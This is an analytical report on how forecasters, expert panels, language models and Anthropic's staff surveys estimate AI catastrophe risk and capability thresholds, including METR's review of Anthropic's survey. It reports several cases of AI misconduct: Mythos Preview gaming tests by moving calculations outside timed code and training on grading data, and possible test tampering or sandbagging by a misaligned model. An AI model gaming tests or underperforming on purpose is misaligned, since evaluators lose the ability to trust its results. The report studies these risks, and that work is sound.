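Superforecasters are used to small probabilities, and experts on a panel can discuss their numbers, so the effect on them is probably much smaller. It is still worth testing before using a panel's answers. Researchers could randomly assign half the experts to answer in percentages and half in odds, and use examples of both common and rare events. One of LEAP's organisers wrote in late 2025 that the panel was already running experiments on framing and answer formats, and that FRI would publish the results.

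## How much do the answers depend on who is asked?

Changing who is asked can move an estimate as much as changing the question. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the two sides' final estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100, but FRI had chosen those 22 people because they disagreed. Studies that recruited more broadly give a better idea of how much the choice of panel matters, though how each one selected its participants still explains part of its results.

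### Four months of argument in 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 32 AI experts, forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI next merged these teams, so that each group had to face the other's arguments. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants gave reasons throughout and wrote more than five million words.

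FRI could not reward forecasters for correctly predicting extinction by 2100, so it gave prizes for good explanations and, for questions about years after 2030, used reciprocal scoring. Each participant predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer those predictions were to the actual answers.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Hadshar, writing with FRI, gives these median estimates of the risk from AI.

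| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The ratio of the experts' estimates to the superforecasters' is smaller for later deadlines. For extinction, it is 200 for 2030, about 37 for 2050 and about eight for 2100. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably about timing, as it was in the adversarial collaboration.

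The experts were more alarmed than the other group about events with no precedent, but the two groups gave similar answers where they had past data to draw on. Both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts at about 0.004% by 2100. Karger thought they agreed because people can consult a historical record of impacts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* found the same pattern in forecasts of global warming and health emergencies, where both groups mostly extended past data in the same way.

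Many of the arguments about AI were about how capable it would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar's summary of the teams' written reasons includes the objection that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. On the other side, forecasters named engineered pathogens and nanotechnology, and argued that an AI might improve itself until it could use them. But the tournament had no question about how capable an AI would have to be to do any of this. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few, including when an unaligned AGI would become dangerous.

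### Why nobody moved

Neither side changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling, they argue, if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the forecast is too distant for the outcome to embarrass them. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

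The first finding is weak evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable should give unremarkable forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, since misjudging other people's opinions after months of discussion suggests that someone wasn't listening carefully. But it doesn't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their minds.

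Fatigue may also have played a part. Experts dropped out much more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), and some who stayed said they had been working for months before the two sides met. One team had a member who thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. Medians limit the effect of a few strange answers, but they can't correct for half the experts dropping out of the debate.

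Longer or better discussion might not have helped. FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### The same forecasters, assuming AGI

In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants for the probability of human extinction, assuming that AGI had arisen by 2070. This was the closest the project came to asking about a capability level. FRI counted AGI as having arisen if cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or if AI had transformed the world just as profoundly.

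| Median estimate of extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, with no assumption about AGI | 2% | 0.225% |
| By 2100, if AGI arises by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| By 2200, if AGI arises by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the tournament's because they cover only the people who answered the later survey, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts.

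When the forecasts assume AGI, the superforecasters' estimate rises more than fourfold and the experts' threefold, so the gap between them narrows from ninefold to sixfold. For risk through 2200, the gap is little more than twofold. For someone with a 1% risk limit who looks only as far as 2100, AGI is past the threshold by the experts' estimate and exactly at it by the superforecasters'. Through 2200, it is past the threshold by both estimates. Whether the two groups disagree about AGI being past the threshold therefore depends on the time period, which the person setting the limit chooses.

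The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, does not say that AI must cause the extinction, so some respondents may have answered a broader question instead of raising their estimate of AI risk. The tournament's estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100 were also 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

The superforecasters' figures are also hard to reconcile. Someone who held both of their estimates for 2100 could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5% (0.225 ÷ 1). Yet the group's median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060. The definitions differ, and people struggle to keep very small probabilities consistent.

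The two groups still largely agreed about what to do. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### How a panel comes to be worried

The tournament's "experts" were not a random sample of people who know about AI. FRI approached organisations that work on existential risk, as well as universities and companies, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

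Estimates also vary within the expert group. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, about a twelfth of the figure for all AI experts and less than the typical superforecaster's. FRI suggests that these experts may deserve more weight if people with better reciprocal scores also tend to forecast more accurately. But reciprocal scores measure how well people predict other participants' forecasts. The superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts with each other.

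A survey of people at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, shows the effect of selection more clearly. Before the meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine of them said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which is higher than the median AI expert's estimate of extinction from AI in the tournament.

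The question did not mention AI, and it included disempowerment, which the tournament left out. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if AIs ran things but human preferences still had a major influence. These differences in wording account for some of the gap between 25% and the tournament's figures, but nobody has measured how much.

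One critic objected that the organisers invite people partly for agreeing with a set of ideas, send them memos by prominent people who hold those ideas, poll them, and then report that leaders in the field agree. The organisers replied that the meeting is about existential risk, that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos, and that the answers varied widely. They had also warned that people who work on these risks have usually already concluded that the risks deserve attention. The complaint about the memos applies mainly to the questions on priorities, but the one about invitations applies to the 25%.

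An invented example shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%. Half of the first group and one in fifty of the second go to work on existential risk. If everyone working on existential risk then met, 50 people would say 30% and 18 would say 2%. The median at the meeting would be 30%, compared with 2% for the whole profession, even though everyone answered honestly and nobody changed their mind.

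People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to attend, because someone who expects it in a century has less reason to work on it now. The organisers asked when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2033. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers about every occupation in similar terms, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of full automation only by 2098. Automating 90% of jobs is easier than automating all of them, and the last few might take decades, but this difference seems unlikely to explain the whole 65-year gap.

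Selection can also hide disagreement by leaving out very worried people. Critics of the summit survey said it may underrepresent several groups, including academic machine-learning researchers, who tend to be less worried, and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who tend to be more worried. McLean's interviews probably missed some of the most pessimistic people too. In the MIT Delphi study, experts decided which risks they knew enough about to rate, which may also have favored responses from more concerned people.

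Selection means the 25% figure can't represent expert opinion in general, but it doesn't show that the figure is too high. The selected people might be better informed than other experts, just as seismologists are right to worry more about earthquakes than other people do.

### Knowing the vocabulary

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a survey to investigate why experts disagree about AI risk ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew several technical ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI safety.

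Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too low, since 37% knew at least a little about it.) Even the alignment problem, the question of how to make AI pursue human values, was new or nearly new to a third of respondents. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with these ideas.

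One explanation is that experts who have never met the arguments for expecting trouble don't expect any. Field leans towards this view and suggests that some skepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. The other explanation reverses cause and effect. People who already find the danger plausible read about it, while researchers who find it silly have no reason to learn the terms.

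Field's data can't separate these explanations, and the link is modest. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Among those who knew the idea well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. If everybody answered, the first group had about 23 people, so the difference amounts to two or three of them.

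Some respondents who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" still held the belief. About half agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. This suggests that knowing the vocabulary partly reflects who a person associates with. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, about ten people, came from a single fellowship programme, which would teach these terms and attract applicants who were already worried.

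Field ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages, picked at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely shifted, and the data were too weak to show that the passages had any effect. Five minutes of reading is a poor test of what longer study would do. Weeks of study also changed opinions little in the adversarial collaboration, but FRI had chosen its skeptics partly for the reasons they gave, so they probably had less to learn than a typical NeurIPS author. A better test would teach a random half of a group of NeurIPS authors over several months and survey both halves again.

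Under either explanation, a panel of people who know the safety literature will probably give higher risk estimates, and so a lower capability threshold. If the first explanation is right, these panelists are also better informed, but if the second is right, the organiser has determined the answer by choosing whom to ask.

Field also found that respondents' beliefs cluster, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that people may not be able to control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 for the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and academics averaged 2.93. Two experts who disagree about this would give different capability thresholds even if they agreed exactly about an AI's test scores, because only one assumes that the AI can be turned off.

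### Whether accuracy can settle whom to trust

The obvious way to choose between groups is to see which forecasts better. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. FRI's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

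| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

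Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four results that surprised them are closely related, because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If they amount to one surprise, the experts gave it two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a modest reason to prefer the experts. If the results were independent, one could multiply each group's four probabilities together, and the experts' product would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. Someone who had trusted the groups equally would then be almost sure that the experts understand AI progress better.

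Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts did worse on other topics, notably climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. So experts may expect their own field to advance quickly whatever the field is, and AI did advance quickly. Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than individual participants. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

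FRI then compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Giving more weight to accurate forecasters would therefore leave the estimate of AI risk much the same.

Even if one group clearly made better short-run forecasts, that wouldn't settle which group is right about catastrophe. Extending a trend works well for test scores and the price of hydrogen, but catastrophes caused by AI have no trend to extend, so forecasting them takes a different skill. Forecasts of AI progress also test only one part of an estimate of catastrophe. The follow-up survey suggests that if the superforecasters became certain that AGI would arise by 2070, they would put extinction by 2100 at about 1%, while the experts, with the same certainty, would say 6%. So even if test scores completely corrected the superforecasters' timelines,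 the groups would still differ sixfold over what AGI would do. The superforecasters might raise their estimate further if AGI arrived long before 2070 and left less time to prepare, but FRI didn't ask about that.

Waiting won't do much to show which group is right either. If humanity survives to 2100, the experts will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%. An observer who trusted the groups equally in 2022 would then trust the experts 49.3% and the superforecasters 50.7%. If the world avoids a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, the experts' share would fall slightly further, to 47.3%. Only the disaster itself would be strong evidence, favouring the experts by more than five to one.

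Some questions that resolve in 2030 will be more useful. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. But this question is also about what AI can do, and its answer would tell us little about whether a system at that level is dangerous.

### Ten per cent from 241 language models

The closest agreement in any of these studies is among AI models. In November 2026, for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question about AI advances from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at each reasoning setting, and Kauk averaged the answers.

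| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

A panel of people this close together would look like a strong consensus. But agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the judges reached their answers independently. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n judges is only as good as averaging

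n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. With 0.9, it is 1.1. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is probably high, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text includes published polls of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers also train their models in similar ways to respond to sensitive questions.

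The spread of the answers can't reveal an error that all the models share, such as a mistaken estimate they absorbed from the same articles. Models released from March 2026 onwards agreed more closely than older ones, but that may only mean that their training data overlap more. Kauk similarly calls the answers unlikely to be independent judgements.

Two findings don't fit the idea that the models simply repeat what they have read. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best guess but raised the top of their range. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models are beginning to know something about their own abilities, but says the data do not show this. More capable models may instead have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk.

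The models' answers about the cause were also similar. Given four options, they chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, whereas the researchers in Clarke and colleagues' survey were much less sure that misalignment would be to blame. Replacing a human panel with simulated experts, as Lorenz and Fritz did, will therefore probably reduce disagreement even if the uncertainty remains. A threshold with a narrow range around it would then look more reliable than the evidence allows.

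### Where the groups agreed

Participants in the tournament agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about the risks, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The other studies that put one question to two groups mostly show the same pattern. The table gives the more worried group's answer first. "Capability level" questions are about whether or when AI will reach a level, or what it would then do to research. The one "risk at a level" question is about extinction, assuming AI has reached a given level. "Overall risk" questions specify no level.

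| Question | Groups | Answers | Did they agree? | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on three AI tests in 2030 | Tournament: AI experts, superforecasters | Little or no difference | Yes | Capability level |
| Year of the first advanced AI system | Tournament: the same | 2046, 2060 | Roughly | Capability level |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | Tournament: the same | 9%, 1% | No | Capability level |
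| AI beats people in 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration: concerned, skeptical | 88%, 90% | Yes | Capability level |
| Threefold acceleration of AI progress, if AI masters month-long research projects | METR pilot: experts, superforecasters | 20.5%, 18% | Yes | Capability level |
| Existing methods can produce AGI (1 to 5) | Field: safety researchers, academics | 3.57, 2.40 | No | Capability level |
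| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arises by 2070 | Tournament: AI experts, superforecasters | 6%, 1% | No | Risk at a level |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | Tournament: the same | 3%, 0.38% | No | Overall risk |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Adversarial collaboration: concerned, skeptical | 20%, 0.12% | No | Overall risk |
| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome within 1,000 years | Adversarial collaboration: the same | 40%, 30% | Roughly | Overall risk |
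| Catastrophic risks are overstated (1 to 5) | Field: safety researchers, academics | 1.57, 3.27 | No | Overall risk |
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | Kauk: language models, AI researchers | Medians 10%, 5% | Roughly on the median, not on the spread | Overall risk |

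## Can a developer's staff survey show that a model is below a threshold?

Most of the panels described so far judged hypothetical AI systems. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on the expert judgement of 16 of its own employees to decide whether a real system had crossed a capability threshold.

A model crosses Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold when it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in question, stresses that this is a very high bar. Doing most of such a researcher's short tasks isn't enough, because the model must also manage long projects dependably. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's safety policy requires strong protection against theft of the model. The company must also write a case that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing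 misaligned goals and explains how it has made them acceptable.

The link to misalignment is indirect. In its Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic wrote that AI models with dangerous goals might do unlimited harm if they were also doing much of the research in important fields, and that humanity could lose control of civilisation entirely. Its staff had not agreed on a probability for this threat, but they thought harm on that scale was at least plausible once AI could automate nearly everything people do to advance such research.

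### Tests that had stopped working

Anthropic had built tests on which a low enough score would show that a model was below the threshold, but Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of them. On a set of scaled-down research tasks, a score below 0.6 counted as proof that a model could not match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and its predecessor had already scored 0.604. In another test, Opus 4.6 made a small language model's training code run 34 times faster, when the pass mark was four times. It failed some tasks, including writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, which would take a person about 40 hours. Its compiler handled 66% of the complex test cases, and the pass mark was 90%.

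Automated tests of short, well-defined tasks can show that a model is below the threshold, but not that it has reached it. A model that fails them can't do a researcher's job, but one that passes may still be unable to run a vague project for a week. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence that a model was below the threshold, and relied on its staff survey instead.

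One advantage of a staff survey is that employees who have watched a model work on their own projects have evidence that doesn't come from the test software. Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, and the company acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle tamper with its own tests that way. However, a model could presumably hold back in daily work too.

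### Sixteen answers and five conversations

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that feeds a model its tasks and lets it act). The company included people from general research channels and maintenance roles, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. It reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well.

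| First answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (less than a 50% chance) | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five people in the last two rows. Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their optimism, such as that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with a person's help. According to the system card, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported a final result of 0 out of 16.

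Respondents had doubts because they thought the model could not manage a week-long task with the usual vagueness by itself and didn't understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. They also said it lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. Several, however, thought it had enough raw ability for the job but was held back by its tools and its grasp of context. Some believed a sufficiently powerful setup would already bring it close to the threshold.

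Anthropic had not set a pass mark for the survey in advance. It said it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company. By that standard, five positive answers out of 16 might not have changed the decision. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the final judgement.

The company called the argument that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models in the near future to cross it. Because of this doubt, it also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The policy would have required that report if the model had crossed the threshold, so a wrong result from the survey would have made little difference.

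In the Risk Report, though, Anthropic used the same survey to support a much bigger claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". Anthropic thought the model's limited ability was enough to establish this, so that part of the report doesn't separately discuss how the model behaves or how people use it. The system card also described a "gray zone", while the Risk Report described a model "far from" being able to fully automate research. The two descriptions are compatible, since automating all of a company's research is harder than replacing one junior employee, but someone who read only the Risk Report would get a more reassuring impression.

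### METR's objections

METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report between March and April 2026 and published two versions of its findings in May. One assessed the report as METR had received it, and the other allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), grades each objection. A "significant" issue adds real uncertainty to a claim, and a "critical" issue, of which METR found none, would make METR reject the main conclusion.

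| Objection | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance" | Significant |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research is an early proxy for other dangerous research | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
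| The survey's title and labels hinted at an answer | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" | Significant (original review only) |
| The report left out that the question assumed only "modest" scaffolding improvements | Minor (original review only) |

The objection about the lowest answer seems the most damaging, because someone who put the chance at 40% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model able to replace an entry-level researcher has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. If all 16 employees thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 was such a model, the risk would be 2%, which is not very low. If they all thought 0.1%, it would be 0.005%. The survey would have reported none out of 16 in both cases.

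As with LEAP's question about progress by 2030, the share of people who choose an answer is not a probability. Even if everyone chooses the same answer, they may still see a worrying chance that it is wrong. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people type any percentage. That would help a great deal, though people struggle to state very small probabilities, as the experiments with percentages and odds showed.

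METR also criticised the follow-up for being one-sided. Suppose that four of 16 employees think the model could replace a researcher and 12 think it couldn't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey then records six positive answers, three of them mistaken. If the organiser speaks only to those six and clears up every misunderstanding, three positive answers remain. The organiser never speaks to the person who wrongly answered "unlikely". In this example the follow-up brings the total closer to the truth, from two too many to one too few, so Anthropic was reasonable to check. But any errors that remain make the model look safer.

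People may also be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in a conversation with a colleague than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the five conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but it worried that the method could lead to such pressure.

Anthropic also told respondents what the survey was for. The title named ASL-4, the next of the company's AI Safety Levels, which set how strict its safeguards must be. The opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. METR thought it was reasonable to mention this purpose, but plausible that doing so nudged employees towards ruling the level out. The most important question was in a table labelled as capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so anyone who ticked "likely" was contradicting the form. METR recommended neutral wording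 for future surveys.

The small sample matters more for the first answers than for the final ones. If Anthropic had drawn its 16 people at random from a large staff, five positive answers would be consistent with anything from about 11% to 59% of the staff agreeing, and even zero positive answers would be consistent with up to about 17%. Anthropic did not draw them at random, so the real uncertainty is harder to state. METR asked for larger samples and for details of what access participants had to the model and for how long. The Risk Report mentions that some of the participants' experience was with non-final versions of Opus 4.6.

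Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it contacted never directly answered the question and was "clearly answering something different". METR wrote that the accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to say so in the public report and to add the word "modest", so the updated review drops both complaints.

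### Faster research without replacing anyone

METR's objection about partial automation concerns the threshold itself, so it would stand even if the survey had been perfect. An AI might do all the practical work of research, including the engineering, experiments and analysis, while people still chose the research direction. AI progress could then speed up enormously even though the AI had replaced nobody.

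If the practical work takes up a share *s* of all research effort and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

The pace would double at a share of 50% and rise fivefold at 80%. These are upper limits, because experiments need computing power and take time however quickly somebody writes the code. But the employees in the survey could all have truthfully answered "unlikely" at a company speeding up in this way. The weaknesses they listed, such as poor taste and no sense of the company's priorities, are mostly weaknesses in choosing a direction, which people would still do in METR's scenario.

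Anthropic's policy puts dramatic acceleration at AI R&D-5, a higher level than the replacement of an entry-level researcher. That order makes sense if acceleration requires AI that can do everything a junior researcher does. If METR is right, acceleration could come before replacement, and a company that relied on the replacement question would miss it. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry, which it quotes in the same Risk Report, cover AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but the question its staff answered covers only full automation of a single junior employee's work.

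Anthropic looked for acceleration in two other ways. It examined how its developers used Claude and found many real tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but an entry-level researcher would find easy. These failures are good evidence against full replacement, but an AI could fail many tasks and still speed up the rest. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving, which bears directly on METR's scenario, and thought with low confidence that the pace had been steady for about a year.

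METR's remaining significant objection concerned research outside AI. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in fields such as energy, robotics and cyberwarfare, reasoning that it understands AI research best. METR thought the proxy was probably sound, but wanted evidence that AI would master AI research before it mastered a field such as dangerous biology. That evidence could come from comparing AI with experts in each field, or from trials of how much AI helps those experts.

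### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's doubts about self-assessment come from a randomised trial that it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for forecasts had expected a reduction of nearly 40%.

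This result is striking because the developers were judging something they had just experienced. Anthropic's staff had the harder task of predicting what a model might do after three months of improvements that nobody had made yet.

The trial doesn't show that Anthropic's employees were wrong, though, or even in which direction they would err. The developers in METR's trial overrated AI. If the employees had the same tendency, a "no" from them would be more convincing, and there would be more reason to distrust their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity. Those estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much output.

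But METR was especially skeptical that people can judge the most a model could do when they haven't spent much time with it. In Anthropic's own tests, for example, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run up to 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffolding and 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. An employee who had used only the standard scaffolding might not have known that the higher result was possible, and the survey required this kind of foresight.

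METR has since had trouble repeating its trial. It began a larger one in August 2025, in which developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. METR considered the data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they would have wanted it for. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the estimated speedups are likely too low. METR thought that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

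These results weaken the claim that AI slows skilled programmers down. But they don't show that programmers have become better at judging how much AI helps them, and a staff survey depends on that judgment.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It also agreed that the model could not fully automate research and was not very close to doing so, but it was uncertain whether that alone was enough to call the risk low.

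METR based this view on other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated much of a risky science. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how its staff used the model, results on a general index of capability, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningfully reassuring but still not sufficient. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original Risk Report.

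Months of harmless public use can't support a decision to release a model, because they come after it. METR sent its final reviews to Anthropic on 27 April, nearly three months after the system card. METR's verdict shows that Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but not whether the same method would have caught a model that had crossed the threshold. For the next model, METR recommended adding measurements that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient AI algorithms are becoming and how much companies spend on inputs to AI research.

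The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing from outside the company, reached a similar conclusion in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead based on a survey of its employees, and thought its system for making these decisions had broken down. But he also thought Anthropic was right to release the model and that other companies' systems were worse.

Anthropic could veto METR's review, because METR was still trying out the process, but it did not do so and removed nothing from the review. For a later report on the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside AI companies, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but had no control over what it wrote. Outside testing on those terms would avoid many of the problems of asking employees whether their company's product is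 dangerous.

Anthropic appears to be the only large developer that has published a staff survey as its main evidence that a model is below a threshold. Other developers don't necessarily have better evidence, since a company can rely on its employees' impressions without surveying them.

### The models after Opus 4.6

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that followed within months. According to *Section 2*, from online notes on the model's system card, one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to with three months of work on its scaffolding.

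Those answers look much like the first answers about Opus 4.6. Five of 16 people, or 31%, had thought replacement likely or already possible. For Mythos Preview the share was at most 28%, counting the one and the four as different people. Yet Mythos Preview was clearly better on most of the same tests. It made the language-model training code run 52 times faster, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6, and its compiler passed 77% of the complex cases, compared with 66%. With samples this small, the surveys could easily have missed a real rise in confidence. The respondents' idea of an entry-level job may also have changed, if junior researchers now spend their time on whatever the latest model can't do.

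Tests, the alternative to surveys, were getting worse as well. Mythos Preview cheated on some of them in ways that earlier models had not. In one, it moved its calculations outside the part of the program that the test timed, and in another it found the data that the test would use for grading and trained on them. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the scores.

*Claude Mythos Preview*, the overview page of the same notes, reports that Anthropic again judged that the threat from automated research did not yet apply, though with less confidence than ever. The trend in its models' capability had also become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, the kind of warning sign that METR had suggested watching for. Anthropic attributed this to the work of human researchers. That may well be correct, but the reading of the trend depends on it, and it is another judgement by the company's own staff.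 Anthropic also gave examples of the model falling short of its research scientists and engineers.

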